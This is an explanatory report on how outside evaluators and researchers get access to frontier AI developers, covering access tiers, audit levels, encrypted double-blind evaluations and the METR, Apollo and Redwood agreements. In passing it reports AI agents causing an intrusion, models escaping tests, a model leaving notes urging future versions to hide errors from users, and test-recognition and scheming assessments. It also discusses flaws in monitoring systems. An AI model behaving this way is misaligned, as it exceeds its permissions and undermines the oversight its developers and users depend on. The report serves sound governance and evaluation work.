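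Thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think there have probably been many other cases that never became public. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so disclosing information that helps a thief reach the weights could undo much of the developer's other safety work.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine the risks of companies giving outsiders access to their AI systems. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which held three online workshops on the subject in late 2025. The paper draws on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Two of its examples of theft did not involve outside evaluators. US prosecutors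 charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the hardware and software Google uses to train AI. OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have sent huge numbers of automated queries to OpenAI's models and used the answers to build its own models.

The closest example to a leak from outside evaluation involved Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the model, including its weights, and someone then posted it on a public file-sharing network. But most evaluators need less access than that, and governance researchers need far less.

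Commercial advantage is the most obvious reason for secrecy. A company that publishes its methods lets competitors skip the failed experiments it paid for. The safety argument is that if a careful company is ahead, publishing what it knows helps less careful companies catch up and leaves everyone less time to make the next generation of models safe. Secrecy can delay rivals for a while, as it did when OpenAI kept its first reasoning model quiet for about ten months. Both arguments favour withholding the same facts, so outsiders may be unable to tell from a system card whether a company is protecting its profits or trying to avoid a race.

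Legal liability gives companies a reason to avoid even collecting some information. A company that counts its near misses creates a record that someone suing it could use to show that it knew about a danger, which can put it at a disadvantage to a competitor that never counted. Naming the sources of training data may also show copyright holders that they have a claim. Some laws restrict sharing directly. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy law, which limits access to some datasets, and export controls, which may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Export controls could be especially difficult for university teams, which often include people from several countries.

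User privacy is a strong reason to withhold chatbot conversations, because people use chatbots to discuss their health, their work and each other. Removing names doesn't always protect users, since the details of a conversation can identify the person who wrote it. Business customers also put their confidential material into prompts.

### Which reasons apply to which facts?

The table below applies these reasons to six kinds of information. The ratings are a judgement about what would happen if a developer published the information rather than showing it to one trusted evaluator. "Theft" means that publication would help someone steal weights or methods, and "commercial advantage" includes the company's reputation.

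| Information | Misuse | Theft | Commercial advantage | Liability | User privacy | Speeding up rivals | Are commercial and safety reasons hard to tell apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | None | None | Some | Weak | None | Some | Yes |
| Training-data sources | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Yes |
| Security architecture | Some | Strong | Weak | Some | Some | Some | Mostly not: the safety reason is strong by itself |
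| Biological-risk test results | Strong for details | Weak | Some | Some | None | Weak | Yes, for the overall result |
| Incident counts | Weak | None | Strong | Strong | Weak | None | No, the reasons are mostly commercial and legal |
| Aggregate usage | None | None | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak | No, the reasons are mostly commercial |

A rival learns very little about how to build a model from its total training compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could have 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, or a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, and neither combination reveals what was in the data. Hurel and colleagues give a low rating to the risk that someone with access to a company's computing infrastructure could reconstruct a model's abilities, although that access reveals how much compute the company needs.

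A better argument for secrecy is that the compute total would reveal how efficiently a company trains its models. If a rival learned that an excellent model had taken surprisingly little compute, it would know that a better method existed and might look for it. But this argument should weaken once competitors have caught up. GPT-4's figure, for example, could hardly have helped a rival once the model was out of date. Developers also release parts of the calculation when it suits them, as OpenAI did with the number of GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra.

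**Training-data sources** are harder to judge. Hurel and colleagues see a high risk that access to training data would help someone reconstruct a model's abilities, because the data can also reveal the developer's methods. They see a medium risk of tampering with the model. Someone who knows which websites a developer collects text from could plant material there for the next model to learn. So a company that refuses to name its sources may be protecting its model, its methods or its position in a copyright case, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Publishing broad categories of data and their proportions would reveal less than listing websites, and would still help a researcher who wants to know, for instance, how much of the data came from users.

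Developers are justified in keeping the details of their security architecture secret, because publishing them could help attackers. But policymakers usually want to know whether the defences are good enough, and an outside specialist can assess that without publishing the details. The company's own assurance is weaker evidence, because secrecy also shields weak defences from criticism.

In tests of biological risk, a company can withhold the prompts and still publish how many people took part, what it compared the model with, and roughly how much the model helped. If it also withholds the overall result, its motives become hard to read, because a finding that a model is dangerous could lead to misuse or damage the company's reputation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the risks of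 giving evaluators deeper access.

**Incident counts** have almost no misuse value. Knowing that a company's models escaped from tests three times doesn't help anyone attack it, though the company might reasonably delay describing a vulnerability that it hasn't fixed. A fair objection is that companies that look harder for incidents may report more of them and so seem less safe. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it went back through its test sessions, and a company that reviewed none could truthfully report that it had found none. Publishing the number of sessions reviewed alongside the number of incidents would mostly solve this problem. Companies could do this now, but Hurel and colleagues note that no comprehensive framework exists yet for publicly reporting incidents in which people misuse or exploit models.

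Companies can usually publish aggregate usage figures without exposing anyone, as long as no group is small enough for readers to identify its members. Anthropic did this with its findings from a million conversations. The main obstacle is probably commercial, because usage figures show competitors which products are growing.

An outsider can sometimes tell why a company withholds information by asking whether the company would show it to someone bound to secrecy. If the company is worried about misuse, theft or rivals, the promise of secrecy should remove most of the worry. A company that still refuses may be more concerned about liability or embarrassment, or it may lack the staff to supervise visitors, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a real constraint.

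### Structured access

Most proposals for sharing sensitive material are forms of structured access, the controlled access mentioned earlier, which is associated with a 2022 work by Toby Shevlane. In the version that Charnock and colleagues describe, outsiders work on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For example, an evaluator might send training examples through an API, have the model fine-tuned on them, and then test the result.

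The same principle works for information as well as models. Companies negotiating a merger already let a small team read confidential records in an isolated "clean room", and keep that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work in similar ways, on the company's premises or on laptops that the company monitors. Charnock and colleagues add document-review rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

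None of this stops people from remembering what they have read, so an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A technical alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement about data without showing the data. In principle, a company could use one to prove something about its training set to an outsider. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

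### Three access levels

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The code does not define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They first separate three things that evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. Time is often the scarcest of the three. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

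At the lowest level, **AL1**, evaluators can send prompts and read answers, sometimes including the chain of thought, and receive minimal documentation. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough to evaluate a minor update to an existing model. AL1 requires only modest security, but a developer still has to limit queries and protect passwords, because an outsider could use the answers to train a copy of the model.

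**AL2** adds partial access to the model's internals and much more information. As Hurel and colleagues apply the levels, an evaluator at AL2 could see facts about the training data and the results of the company's own tests. AL2 is meant for a model that is significantly more capable than the previous one.

At **AL3**, evaluators can see almost everything, including the weights, training data, internal findings and security architecture. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level when there is a step change in capabilities, or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. It also needs the most protection. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers screen evaluators, log their sessions, and keep the weights in an environment that nobody can export data from. Evaluators would have to destroy their data afterwards, and their credentials should expire automatically so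 that attackers can't use forgotten accounts.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. Prompting a model and reading evaluation results are rated the least dangerous overall. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative, since some of the threats are hypothetical and companies disclose few incidents. Even so, the ranking is encouraging for governance researchers, who do not need to alter a model and would often be satisfied with the evaluation results.

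The levels suit governance researchers less well. Each level up adds both model access and information, even though Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate needs. Someone studying compute thresholds might want a public chatbot and the full training records, which matches none of the three levels. In Hurel and colleagues' version of the scheme, full hardware specifications come only at AL3, alongside the weights. A researcher who wanted to know what chips a company had used would therefore need access designed for people who study the internals of models.

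### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the company as well as the model, so they include more of what a governance researcher wants to know. The costs below are rough estimates from the paper.

| Level | Length | Some of what the auditor sees | Cost | Example of a conclusion |
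|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of the model, chains of thought, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, compute allocation records, past incidents, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release procedure |
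| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, detailed compute accounts, any decision or process the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and facilities at short notice | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to a compute limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

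At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. AAL-1 is therefore a poor way to check a declared compute figure, although Brundage and colleagues describe it as the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors can compare the figure with the company's compute records, but they could miss a training run the company had hidden. AAL-3 is the lowest level designed to find major hidden runs, and AAL-4 is meant to find even those a company has tried hard to conceal. A legislature that wants to know whether one announced model is above a compute threshold could probably rely on AAL-2, but it would need at least AAL-3 to find out whether the company has any other model above it.

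In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting confidential material and agreed on methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were unsure about both. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test models in environments that keep confidential material from leaking and prevent the company from watching. A company that knew what the tests were could train its next model to pass them. At AAL-3, a separate oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. At AAL-4, some auditors may need government security clearances.

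### A test the developer could not see

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. An evaluator who tests a closed model through an API sends every question to the company that built it. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise.

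In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that replaced part of this trust with encryption. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. The main evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on prompts about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, had never run through any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

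*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that ran in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks that this is the software it agreed to.
2. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
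3. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the model on the prompts.
4. The results go to whoever the two sides chose in advance, and the enclave shuts down.

In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff scored them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used the same software. That trial used only GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset. As far as its organisers know, the new pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

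The pilot still required trust in Google. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limitations. The pilot was probably still better than a promise not to keep the prompts.

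The pilot shows that the method can run, but Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, AVERI and OpenMined, report no test scores, so outsiders learn nothing new about Gemini's safety. The pilot used a single H100, and the largest models would need a cluster of encrypted machines. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

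A governance researcher could use the same technique to ask about a company's records instead of its model. Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends a balance to the enclave, which outputs only who has more. A company could similarly send in its training logs, and the enclave would output only whether total training compute was above 10²⁶ FLOP. But the enclave can prove only which program it ran, not that the logs were genuine. Someone would still have to check them against the company's hardware, which is part of what an AAL-3 audit would do.

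### Can a policy researcher use what they can't cite?

These schemes mainly serve auditors and evaluators, whose job is to see confidential material and give an opinion on it. Policy researchers, however, have to persuade people who haven't seen the evidence. If they read a company's incident log under a confidentiality agreement and tell a legislature that the law needs changing, legislators have to take their word for it, and other researchers can't check their reasoning.

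Access could leave a researcher worse off. If they see a model's true training compute and later publish a close estimate based on public sources, the company may suspect a leak, and the researcher can't easily prove otherwise. A cautious researcher might stop publishing on the subject.

Brundage and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary of each audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Everyone else would get a standard account of what the auditor examined, how confident it was, and what it concluded. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to remove, an arbitrator would decide. A researcher could cite the summary without seeing confidential material or signing anything.

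An auditor's summary would work well for questions with short answers. "The auditor confirmed that training compute was between 1 and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP" is enough to show that California's law covers a model, and reveals little to a rival. Similar statements could give the number of incidents, or whether a company's security met a named standard. A summary is less useful for finding out why something happened. To learn whether a model's bad behaviour came from its training data or from the way it generalised, a researcher would need the evidence itself, or an auditor willing to investigate.

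The comparison with financial auditing, which Brundage and colleagues often draw on, is also limited because AI developers have no equivalent of a company's accounts. Investors don't see a company's ledgers, but they see its accounts, which follow set rules and contain the same kinds of figures every year. The auditor's opinion is useful because it applies to those published figures. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Without them, an auditor could honestly confirm that a summary was fair even though it left out the figure a researcher needed. Governance researchers could help, without seeing anything confidential, by proposing which figures every summary should contain.

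## What access can outsiders get by agreement with a developer?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. A month later, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four outside organisations. All five agreements were with technical evaluators. Governance researchers can sometimes get cheaper access to a model, but otherwise they depend mostly on what the evaluators publish.

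### Research credits

The lightest arrangement is a research credit, which lets an approved researcher use a developer's API free or at a discount. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that only some offered subsidised access. Harrington and Vermeulen did most of their research in March and April 2024. The developers chose who got into their programmes, so they could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed little commercial threat.

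Whether a policy researcher qualifies depends on how a programme defines research. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss a definition from EU law that covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main purpose is research or teaching. They warn that it may exclude people whose organisations also do advocacy, as many policy non-profits do. A developer that used this definition could accept a university computer scientist and turn down a think-tank researcher with the same question.

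Credits would save most policy researchers little money. Sending 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each to Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 at its current price, plus the cost of the answers. Credits also provide only model access, while researchers usually lack information. None of the leading developers that Harrington and Vermeulen studied gave outsiders access to training data or shared anything about usage trends. Some companies have since begun to publish usage data. Harrington and Vermeulen also suggest collecting such data directly from the public, which could mean asking users to donate their chats.

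### The call for a safe harbour

Anyone can test a public model without joining a programme, but they may lose their account for it. To find out whether a chatbot will write election disinformation, a researcher has to ask it to, and the developer may not be able to tell this from misuse. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could suspend researchers when enforcing their terms of service, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. A researcher who breaks the terms might also worry about a lawsuit.

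In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, called for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish people who test a model in good faith and report problems responsibly. Some developers already made a similar promise in their policies on reporting security flaws, but Harrington and Vermeulen thought such promises might be too weak to stop legal risks from discouraging research. In July 2023, seven companies had also told the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. That commitment might not help someone studying political bias, which isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense.

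A good safe harbour would help a policy researcher check whether a public model behaves as described in its system card. Like research credits, however, it would not give them any unpublished information.

### Testing before release

Some outside organisations can test a model before its public release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers now get days instead of weeks for their tests. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap prevents them from running large tests.

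The public mostly sees the results as short conclusions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models or groups of models since August 2024 and gives the main finding of each in a sentence or two. For example, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A policy researcher can cite these findings but can't judge from the list how strong the evidence is.

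### What a reviewer sees that the public does not

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, documents in which the company argues how dangerous its models are. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received three kinds of non-public evidence:

- existing internal documents, some of them without redactions
- written answers to METR's questions
- interviews with key employees

In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both Anthropic's argument and the redactions made for the public version. A reviewer who has read both versions can tell readers of the public one whether a missing passage would change their minds, without revealing what it contains.

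METR's next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the possible answers were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

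METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed.

An outsider could have made some of these criticisms; anyone who saw the survey's sample size could say it was too small. But somebody who read only Anthropic's summary of the answers would probably not have noticed that an answer was missing. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review should have benefited readers who never saw the confidential material.

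METR's reviews would have come too late for a legislature that wanted an outside opinion before a model went on sale. METR published this review on 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, METR described the access independent researchers would need to investigate such an incident. According to The Decoder, they would have to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

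OpenAI offered METR and Redwood Research two days on its premises. Reuters reports that the access grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. With only two days, they would have based their findings on the incomplete set.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, also had far too much to read, and full access is less useful when evaluators don't have time to read everything. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

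METR and Redwood published the report on 26 August, with non-public information redacted by OpenAI. They said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been lost. They praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they wrote and redacted.

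In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

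OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary. The agreement let OpenAI redact sensitive information and barred the researchers from revealing that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

### Promises, and a fight over publication

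In September, both companies promised outsiders much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which he promised would be "employee-like". A few days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

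More than 200 researchers then signed a letter calling for evaluators to have, at minimum, broad access to the companies, control over their own findings, and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four measures, but the accord did not specify how the evaluation should work.

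The companies offered less in negotiations than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that reviewers it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, but said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. These terms were already better than those of the summer pilot.

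### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, and the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions.
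3. Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

METR is in the third tier. Its six employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

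The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding customer data protects users, but it may also prevent METR from studying how businesses use Claude. If Anthropic counts the number of parameters as part of the architecture, METR also can't use the standard formula to calculate training compute, which matters to anyone interested in compute thresholds. METR might still be able to work out the figure from the hardware records, but Anthropic could then ask to redact it.

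### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but that the access is "nothing like employee level". Each partner has a different task:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
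- Transluce will check the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to find out whether a model is aligned after post-training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of its findings.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may get source code, training data, technical documents and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from it.

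The table compares four of the five agreements. It omits Goodfire's agreement because its published terms are the vaguest. Where an agreement's redaction rule is unclear, the table gives OpenAI's usual practice.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | From October 2026 | Four months | First phase of a pilot | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
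| What evaluators may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, data, training results and some unreleased models, for agreed claims and periods | Versions of a model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and results, safety documents |
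| Whom they may interview | Unclear | Staff OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Staff OpenAI approves |
| Who controls publication | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo, but it can't freely use what staff tell it | METR can publish its findings | Transluce, except for results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the developer may redact | Narrowly defined passages, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions | Confidential information | Confidential information |
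| Who pays | METR takes no payment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | METR takes no payment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing |

METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and tokens.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed published terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security, or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI can't withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would have trouble proving that it had done so. If OpenAI redacts the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can still publish the conclusion and explain how the redaction affects it.

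The rule on interviews is stricter. If an approved engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report this only if it finds independent proof, for instance in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. A policy researcher would then learn only that Apollo was missing some evidence.

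Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the main outside objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

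### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly about its access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo couldn't credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis.

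Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions during the talks. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much access OpenAI will allow.

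The scope matters because of what Apollo has agreed to assess. It is supposed to judge four claims about OpenAI's models:

1. Training did not reward them for subverting their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Data from one part of one training run could help assess the first claim, but a problem could arise in another part of the run or in another run. OpenAI has reported that during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone examining a different model's training might never have seen those notes. Assessing the third claim requires records of how staff use models inside the company.

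Chen's reply may mean that OpenAI plans to widen the access later, since Apollo's work has two stages and the first report is about training. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would also disappoint OpenAI, if it hoped the evaluation would reassure people.

### Three dismissals

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about how staff deal with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account, in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He had been warning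 for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking, and he believed these warnings were the real reason.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and that he denies leaking any. In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely about safety.

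OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express published in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also said that the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that being able to monitor models is important, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside evaluators.

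The two accounts partly overlap. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. An employee could share something with an evaluator believing it was part of the job, while the company considered it a leak. OpenAI also says the case involved more than that. It has not publicly described the information or how the three researchers handled it, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified.

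Other staff may be affected in the same way whoever is right. An employee who can't tell which conversations with METR are acceptable has a good reason to avoid them, whatever protection whistleblower law might offer. This would probably affect governance researchers too, because much of what they hear informally comes from people like these three, who worked on safety and talked to outsiders. Policy researchers also have no contract that makes talking to them part of anyone's job.

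### Are hand-picked reviewers independent?

Critics say an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated chooses the investigators and sets the terms. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of an evaluator's team. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a possible conflict of interest, but evaluators also describe pressure from companies' control over access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report is stronger evidence, since they were describing their own work.

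Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a developer's money, but it still needs access, which donors can't provide. Goodfire has a more obvious conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its work looks much like an ordinary contract for OpenAI.

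Evaluators have publicly criticised companies that gave them access. METR rejected Anthropic's evidence in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. METR and Redwood published vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, and METR got another agreement. Apollo criticised OpenAI during its own evaluation. These cases make it hard to believe that evaluators simply defer to the companies. But outsiders cannot see which criticisms evaluators toned down or which evaluators companies never invited.

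The companies' main argument for limiting access is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. This is plausible because one evaluator, METR, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to public models and another in which they probed its public systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but the incidents show why a developer might worry about leaks.

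Reuters reports that, as precautions, the companies discussed having staff watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Having staff watch may discourage employees from speaking frankly. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so applying the second precaution to whole organisations would limit who could do the work. METR's two agreements suggest that the companies haven't done this, though the rule could still apply to individuals.

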